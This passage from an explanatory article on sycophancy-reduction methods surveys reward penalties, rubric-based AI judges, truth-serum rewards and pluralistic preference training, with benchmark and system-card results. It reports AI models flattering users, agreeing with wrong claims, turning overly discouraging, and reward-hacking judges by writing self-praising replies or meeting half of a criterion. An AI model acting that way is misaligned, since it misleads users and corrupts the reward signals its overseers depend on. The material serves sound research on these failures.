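| Pressure resistance | 1 minus the chance that the reply contradicts the baseline | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Context fidelity | Chance that the baseline implies the reply | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Position consistency | Chance of implication minus chance of contradiction, only when the evidence opposes the user | −0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
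| Agreement penalty | Subtracts 1 for hedging, and the chance that the reply follows from the user's opinion | −0.90 | −0.02 | −1.10 |
| Total | | −1.66 | 2.74 | −0.10 |

The vague reply scores well on pressure resistance because it contradicts nothing. The last two terms are there mainly to stop the policy from exploiting this.

The fifth term, factual correctness, applies only to mathematics and physics. Its formula is the same as the one for context fidelity, so it gives that measurement more weight and doesn't check the answer against an outside source. If the baseline leaves out the postage, the reward will be higher for replies that leave it out too.

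The agreement penalty subtracts points for endorsing the user's opinion even when the evidence supports it, so it penalises earned approval as well as unearned approval. At £35 a box, a reply that rightly calls the plan sound would lose points on this term but gain them on others. The deduction for hedging could similarly discourage honest uncertainty when the evidence is mixed.

The first attempt at training collapsed. Mohsin and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several replies to each prompt, in this case four, and rewards each one according to how far its score lies above or below the group's average:

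$$\text{advantage of reply } i = \frac{R_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If all four replies score the same, the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The policy drifted towards very short, non-committal answers with nearly equal scores. By step 400, the average reply was under 60 tokens and the divergence from the starting model had jumped to 0.74.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate its own pressure-free answers. They then gave no reward to replies of fewer than 60 words and strengthened the penalty for drift. With these changes, replies from Llama 3.1 averaged about 271 tokens, with a divergence of 0.004.

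The imitation step was harmful on its own. When the user claimed the highest authority on a matter of opinion, Llama 3.1 kept its position in 88.7% of replies before training, 74.1% after imitation alone, and 95.2% after the full training. Training only on prompts without pressure apparently doesn't teach a model to withstand it.

Across seven models, the average share of replies that kept their position under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on matters of opinion. These gains are small because the models already resisted most of the pressure. Removing one term at a time from the reward gives clearer evidence that the terms have different effects. Without the pressure-resistance term, the drift in Llama 3.1's answers between low and high pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the agreement penalty, the score for hedging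 and agreement rose from 0 to 0.29, while drift hardly changed.

It is harder to judge whether the policy also became better at using evidence, because the paper defines its two measures of this differently in the main text and in an appendix. A high score on one of them is good under the main-text definition but bad under the appendix definition.

SycophancyEval provides an outside test, with forms of pressure that were absent from training. The largest gain came when the user suggested a wrong answer:

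| Model | Sycophantic answers before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1% | 61.2% | −16.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 55.0% | −16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 53.1% | −16.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.3% | 64.1% | −16.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.8% | 58.9% | −15.9 |

A gain of up to 17 points across five models suggests that they learned more than a response to particular phrases. All five still gave in to wrong suggestions more than half the time. Fein and colleagues found that editing reward models reduced agreement with users who were right. This test can't rule out the same problem because it used only wrong suggestions.

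The improvement did not extend to every kind of sycophancy. On the ELEPHANT benchmark, validation and indirectness fell by 11 to 18 points, but the models still accepted users' moral judgements and framing of problems as readily as before. Drift also did not improve when users stressed how much effort they had put into an opinion.

The method largely fails to address praise, since none of the five terms measures it. A reply could call the candle seller a brilliant entrepreneur, report the £3 loss in the next sentence and still earn nearly full marks. The reward also contains no human ratings. Most developers would want to add it to an ordinary reward model that captures helpfulness and tone, and would then have to decide how to weight the two.

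### Sycophancy scores in commercial training

Commercial developers already combine rewards in this way. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it uses many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and that the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. Three months later, it said it had added a signal for sycophancy. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it scored replies for sycophancy on conversations typical of real use and used the scores as a reward signal in training.

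On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, the main GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

These improvements are large, and the figures from real traffic are more persuasive because nobody chose those conversations to resemble the training data. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides this reward, so the comparison can't show how much the reward contributed. OpenAI also did not explain what produced the score, how much weight it had, or whether a separate grader measured the results. If the same grader produced the score and measured the results, some of the measured fall could reflect sycophancy that the grader fails to detect, as with the imperfect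 detector above.

Later system cards make progress hard to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August update, has a score for emotional reliance on the chatbot but no section on sycophancy. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) includes sycophancy among the "concerning propensities" to measure. Gizmodo reported that the new model scored 0.19 for sycophancy when it reasoned first and 0.23 when it didn't, up from 0.07 for its predecessor. The xAI and OpenAI scores come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two companies' models, but xAI's own comparison shows that sycophancy can roughly triple from one version to the next.

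A new fault can also appear as the sycophancy score falls. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic reported that sycophancy had improved markedly since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. The two changes may be unrelated, but training a policy to avoid approval could well cause both. If a candle seller had raised the price to £35, a model that still looked for reasons to doubt the plan would be unhelpful.

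## Replacing human ratings with written criteria and AI judges

A sycophancy penalty corrects a reward that people's ratings have already shaped. Developers can also rely less on those ratings and take the reward from automatic checks or from an AI judge that applies written criteria.

A program that subtracts £23 from £20 gets −£3 regardless of the candle seller's pride or any compliments in the reply. An AI judge didn't write the plan, so the reply's praise isn't addressed to it, and it can read the cost table for all 30,000 pairs without getting tired. Developers can also inspect written criteria. According to *From Constitutions to Control*, an explicit reward separates what judges happen to prefer from what developers want the model to learn. A developer who finds an unwanted incentive can change one weight instead of collecting new ratings.

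Written criteria may even keep a bias in preference labels out of the reward. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers altered the labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models became more biased as the share of altered labels grew, while policies trained with a rubric hardly changed. The rubric had an item for treating men and women differently but none for which of them benefits, so a preference for stereotypes could have little effect on the reward. A rubric without any item for pleasing the user might exclude a liking for praise in the same way, unless a related item such as warmth also rewards praise. The judge can also introduce this bias, since the AI judges tested in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose flattering replies far more often than people did.

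### From a rubric to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical formula. Each prompt has a list of criteria, and criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for things a reply should do and negative for things it shouldn't. An AI judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion describes the reply and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

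$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

so a reply earns points for meeting the positive criteria and for avoiding the negative ones, and the total lies between 0 and 1. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, checking an answer against a key is the special case with a single criterion.

Developers can set the weights by hand or fit them to a judge's choices. *From Constitutions to Control* fitted weights for Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which had all ranked replies under the same constitution. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, so the written principles alone did not determine what the reward encouraged. As one remedy, the researchers restricted the signs of the weights in advance so that an undesirable behaviour could never earn points.

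The policy can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they asked three leading models whether the policy deserved credit for the criteria it had just started to earn credit on. With the weak judge, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion.

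Some problems remained even with the stronger judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the model before training. Replies had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. Flattery could grow in the same way under a rubric that doesn't mention it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to see whether a policy would exploit them. When the judge gave a bonus to replies that praised themselves, the policy eventually learned to write such replies. It scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus. A bonus for phrases that bless the reader reduced the score only to 43.2, and in a second set of tasks the policy never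 learned to exploit it. The risk from a judge's bias therefore depends on how easily the policy discovers the behaviour that the bias rewards.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes such exploitation harder by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step, and gets the best results when it ignores 30% to 50%. This helps when the judge misapplies sound criteria, but it would do little about a criterion that rewards agreement by design.

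### Twenty well-meaning values

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether such criteria arise when nobody asks for them. They started with 3,602 labels for values seen in real conversations with AI and used a language model to find those most likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. They narrowed the 50 strongest candidates to 20 that differed in meaning, including empathy, mentorship and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value. Neither its instructions nor the rubrics mentioned sycophancy.

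Many of the rubrics nevertheless described it. The social harmony rubric favours replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The supportiveness rubric rewards replies that validate the user's views and penalises those that challenge the user's position or highlight limitations. Under that rubric, the reply that tells the candle seller about the £3 loss scores lower.

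Each value also had a second rubric that prioritised its opposite, such as honest, critical assessment instead of supportiveness. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, separately on each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps of GRPO. The judge scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted this score to a reward with $r = (\text{score} - 1)/4$. The baseline was a further run with a value-neutral judge. The researchers measured inappropriate agreement on 3,328 test messages, using their own grader rather than the training judge.

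| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral baseline | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (average of 20) | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the model trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. Supportiveness had the largest difference, at 5.98 percentage points. The average difference grew throughout training:

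| Training step | Difference between emphasised and suppressed (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The effect grew about as much in the second half of training as in the first, so a longer run might have made it larger.

The consistency across 20 values is good evidence that a model can learn agreement from a judge's criteria. The effect is small, though, given how blunt some of the rubrics were. The "user compliance" rubric, for example, favours replies that never push back, which is effectively sycophancy. About two thirds of the 2.95-point effect came from emphasised rubrics raising agreement above the baseline, and the rest from suppressed rubrics lowering it.

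When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, emphasising self-expression or context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising realistic expectations or clinical precision reduced it. The direction of the effect tends to follow the rubric's wording. The self-expression rubric rewards making the user feel validated, and the realistic-expectations rubric penalises failing to correct unrealistic assumptions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore present their result as a demonstration of a mechanism, not as an estimate of how often commercial rubrics cause sycophancy. They used one small model and one training algorithm, and they had chosen the 20 values in the first experiment for their likely effect.

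### Rewriting the supportiveness criterion

The supportiveness rubric treats being kind to the user and endorsing the user's view as the same thing. *FIGS* (2026), an evaluation of sycophancy in longer conversations, scores them separately. One score covers sentences the user could act on, such as "ready to launch". The other covers whether the reply responded to something personal the user disclosed, such as effort or self-doubt, regardless of agreement. The judge must quote the sentence that supports any serious charge.

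A rubric for the candle plan could follow the same division. It could also borrow wording from the rubric for "balanced criticism", one of the randomly chosen values, and ask for praise and criticism "in proportion to what the content actually merits".

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges something specific that the user put into the work, such as care over the branding | +1 |
| States the most serious error in the plan | +2 |
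| Explains what would fix that error | +1 |
| Describes the plan as better than the facts support (the judge must quote the sentence) | −3 |
| Belittles the user, or reports a fault that the plan doesn't have | −3 |

If the plan has no serious error, the second and third criteria count as met. They are separate because Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often mark a two-part criterion as met when only one part is. The next table applies the formula to five replies. The scores under the original rubric are guesses at what a judge would give, converted to the same scale.

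| Price | Reply | Original rubric | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | "Creative, thorough and ready to launch" | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| £20 | Kind correction | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| £20 | Curt but accurate correction | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| £35 | "Creative, thorough and ready to launch" | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| £35 | Kind reply that invents a fault | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Kindness adds only 0.1 to the score here, but that can be enough to affect training, because GRPO rewards replies relative to their group. If two replies in a group of four correct the plan kindly and two do so curtly, the group's mean score is 0.95 and its standard deviation is 0.05, so the kind replies get an advantage of +1 and the curt ones −1. Once the policy reliably finds the loss, GRPO reinforces replies based on their tone.

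Nobody has trained a model on these criteria, and they depend on the judge reading the cost table correctly. A developer could have a program do the subtraction and give the judge the result, but the judge would still have to decide whether the facts justify the word "creative".

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Two recent proposals aim to provide a signal that depends on neither the user's approval nor an answer key. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method devised in 2004 for getting honest answers from survey respondents when nobody can check the answers. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

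Here the respondents are 64 replies that one model writes to the same true-or-false question, after the user has stated an opinion. Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of replies that give answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. A reply with answer $a$ and prediction $y$ earns

$$u = \log\frac{\bar{x}_a}{\bar{y}_a} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(\bar{x}\,\|\,y)$$

The first term, the information score, is positive when the answer is surprisingly common. The second, the prediction score, is a penalty for predicting the split badly.

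Suppose the user insists that a false statement is true. Of the 64 replies, 40 answer "false" and 24 answer "true", and all of them predict an even split. "False" received 62.5% of the answers, more than the predicted 50%, so its information score is 0.22, while the score for "true" is −0.29. Every reply also loses 0.03 for its inaccurate prediction. The totals are 0.19 for "false" and −0.32 for "true", so training shifts the model towards "false" without using the correct answer.

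The method relies on an honest answer being evidence about the other answers. If a model reaches "false" by its own reasoning, that is some evidence that other replies will say "false" too. Predictions made with "true" replies lack that evidence, so they underestimate how common "false" will be. Merely repeating the user's opinion provides no such evidence. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions about the replies and in large enough groups, a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one.

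They don't prove that training will reduce sycophancy. If every reply gives the same answer and predicts this agreement with certainty, all the rewards are zero and the model stops learning, even if that answer repeats the user's mistake. "Honest" also means faithful to the model's own belief, so a model that overlooks the postage and believes the candle plan makes money would earn its reward for saying so.

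The researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others. The share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. They also trained the model on each part of the reward alone, on correct answers, and on two related survey methods:

| Reward | Change in answers that flip (points) | Change in accuracy under pressure (points) |
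|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum | −19.0 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Correct answers, from a key | −18.0 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11.3 | −13 |

The information score failed when used alone, which fits the theory because nothing then keeps the predictions accurate. But the theory doesn't explain why the prediction score worked alone, since that score doesn't depend on which answer the reply gives. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested explanations. They tell the model in the prompt that surprisingly common answers earn a reward, which may by itself discourage agreement. Alternatively, replies that side with the majority may also tend to predict the split better. Training with the same prompt and random rewards would help test the first explanation.

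The last two rows raise more doubts about the theory. Robust Bayesian Truth Serum has a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups, but it did not make the model less sycophantic. Peer Truth Serum has a weaker guarantee and worked nearly as well as the full method. The researchers suspect that giving rarer answers a higher reward is what reduces sycophancy, but they ran each version only once.

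The result has also been hard to repeat on other models. With the same questions and ordinary prompt, flips rose slightly for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. They fell by 9 points for Phi-3, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to pick a version saved before training collapsed. Ordinary training on labelled examples cut SmolLM3's flips to 1% using about an eightieth of the computation. The method is therefore most attractive where labels are scarce, and so far it works only on questions with a fixed set of answers.

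### Work with no answer key

Most praise is for work that has no such set of answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that checkable rewards are useful only where there is a verifiable truth. For the candle plan, a program can refute "ready to launch" and partly test "thorough" by looking for missing costs, but it can't assess "creative".

*From Constitutions to Control* includes a criterion for sycophancy that needs no answer key. The judge obtains a second reply to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the verdict changes. An earlier draft of this criterion penalised praising language, but the researchers replaced it because praise can be deserved. A second criterion penalises moving away from the user's view to look independent, which should discourage needless criticism. The researchers raised the penalty on both criteria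 and used the resulting reward to select training examples. All three models' ratings of a text then depended less on whether the user claimed to like it. The improvement carried over from poems and mathematical solutions to arguments, although some dependence remained.

This test will catch a model that calls the branding creative only when the seller sounds proud, but a model that calls everybody's branding creative will pass because its verdict never changes.

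Personal conflicts have no answer key either, but they do involve other people. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, have the model imagine what those people would accept. Given a user's account of a conflict, the method works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the model lists the people affected and keeps the three most relevant.
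2. The model being trained writes ten replies, some of them from those people's points of view.
3. The frozen copy classifies each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back, then simulates whether each affected person, and the user, would accept or veto that stance.
4. Replies that everyone accepts become the preferred half of preference pairs, and replies that anyone vetoes become the rejected half.

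The model then learns from these pairs directly, without a reward model. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks whether they can let an AI write their conference reviews. The researcher might accept a reply about prioritising self-care, but the people whose papers are under review might veto it.

Across four model families, the main results were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
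| General advice: gap between the model's and people's rates of endorsing the user | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| User states an intention to cause harm: model endorses it | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Online community judged the user to be in the wrong: model clears them | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Both sides describe the same conflict: model clears both | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The ideal value in every row is zero. The improvements are large, especially as the same model family supplies all the judgements. The researchers used human judgement once, to adjust the prompts and settings until the model endorsed users about as often as people do on a separate set of advice questions.

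The endorsement rates in the first two rows count only replies that take an explicit stance. On statements of harmful intent, Qwen3-8B took a stance in 16% of replies before training and 86% afterwards, so its endorsement rates before and after training cover very different shares of its replies. Taking a stance more often is arguably an improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a model to stay neutral, and when a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it said the user's feelings were valid and did not address the cheating.

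The trained model also blamed more users whom the online community had cleared. It did not show this over-criticism when both sides described the same conflict. Its errors there were split about evenly between clearing both sides and blaming both. The researchers add that simulated people may reflect the model's stereotypes, and that the community's verdicts come from Reddit users, whose norms many people don't share.

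The method works better for conflicts than for compliments because it depends on someone having a reason to object. A friend who had lent the candle seller money would veto the phrase "ready to launch". But few people besides the seller have a stake in whether a reply calls the branding creative, so probably no one would veto exaggerated praise for it.
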